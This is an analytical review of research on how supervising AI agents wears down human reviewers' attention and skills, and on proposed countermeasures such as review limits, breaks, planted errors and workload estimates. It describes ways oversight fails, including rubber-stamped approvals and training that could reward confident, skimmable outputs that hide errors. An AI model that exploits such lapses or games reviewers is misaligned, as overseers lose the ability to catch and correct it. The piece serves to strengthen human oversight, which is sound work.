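Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. Agents repeatedly ask for permission, and because most requests are harmless, people start to approve them without much thought. People also get less practice at the work, so they become worse at recognising serious mistakes, as Bainbridge warned about industrial automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that companies may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired people approve whatever looks convincing, training could reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make errors even harder to catch.

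The argument combines fatigue during a session with loss of skill over months. Research on vigilance and automation gives good reason to expect attention to decline during long, repetitive reviews, but the evidence for loss of skill comes largely from people who used AI to do their work, not from people who supervised agents. For example, the paper cites a study that found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. That does not show that they had lost the ability to write, or that supervising an agent would have the same effect. The paper also draws on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, but Passi took part in both, so the two papers are not independent. Nobody has demonstrated the predicted effect on training.

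Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that search engines only return results for people to judge, while agents take actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Duthu's experience partly supports the objection, because better agents and a better display made supervision easier within three months.

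A stronger objection is that people could get worse at oversight while the overall results improve. Suppose an agent gets 10 of 100 results wrong and its supervisor catches six, so four errors get through. A year later, a better agent gets four of 100 wrong and the supervisor, now out of practice, catches one, so three errors get through instead of four.

This reply works best when errors are similarly serious. If one of the three remaining errors deletes a customer database, the company may be worse off than it was with four small bugs. The case for protecting people's skills is therefore strongest where agents can do rare but serious damage. Researchers could test whether those skills decline by having some developers write code by hand one day a week for a year, and regularly giving them and a comparison group code with known defects to review.

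### Limiting and measuring reviewers' load

One response to overload is to limit how many agents a person may supervise. The BCG survey report recommends such limits and compares them to the norms for how many employees one manager can oversee, but the survey did not test any particular number. Osmani suggests that people stop adding agents when they notice they are reviewing less carefully. This rule allows for differences between tasks, but people may not notice, as the overconfident participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did not.

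A limit also leaves open who will do the rest of the work. At the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed 89% of changes in early 2025 and 68% in April 2026. To keep each reviewer's workload at the early 2025 level, people could have reviewed only about 43% of changes in April 2026. Reviewing 89% at that workload would have required about twice as many reviewers as the company had. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the amount and depth of human review and decide in advance which changes can do without it.

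Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. They also suggest that companies look for signs of fatigue in reviewers' behaviour, such as approving just as many results in less time. But reviewers may also speed up as they gain experience, and those who know they are being timed can leave a page open while they do something else. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could misuse.

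Planting known errors in agents' work is a more direct test, and the paper suggests giving reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. But a few planted errors are not enough to judge one person. Suppose a rested reviewer catches 60% of errors and a tired one catches 30%, and a company plants five errors and orders a break for anyone who misses at least four. The rule would send about 53% of tired reviewers on a break, along with 9% of rested ones. A company would learn more by combining the results of many reviewers, for example to see whether people miss more errors after two hours. The paper proposes these measures but does not report a trial of them.

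*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes estimating a person's cognitive load from their surroundings instead of from the person. Its example is a submarine crew member who tracks contacts and also reviews an AI system's explanations of possible cyberattacks. The system would treat load as high if there were more than 15 contacts, or if the submarine had manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. It would then hold back minor cyber alerts and log them for later inspection, but still show the crew member a sample to keep them in practice.

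Estimating workload from the number of contacts would avoid attaching sensors to the crew, but the count is a crude measure because some contacts take far longer to check than others. The estimate also covers the whole control room, so it could miss one overloaded person. Conklin and colleagues say that the thresholds still need calibration and that it is only a hypothesis that such data can predict worse reviewing. They could test it by planting cyber alerts during simulated watches and checking whether crews miss more of them when the estimated workload is high.
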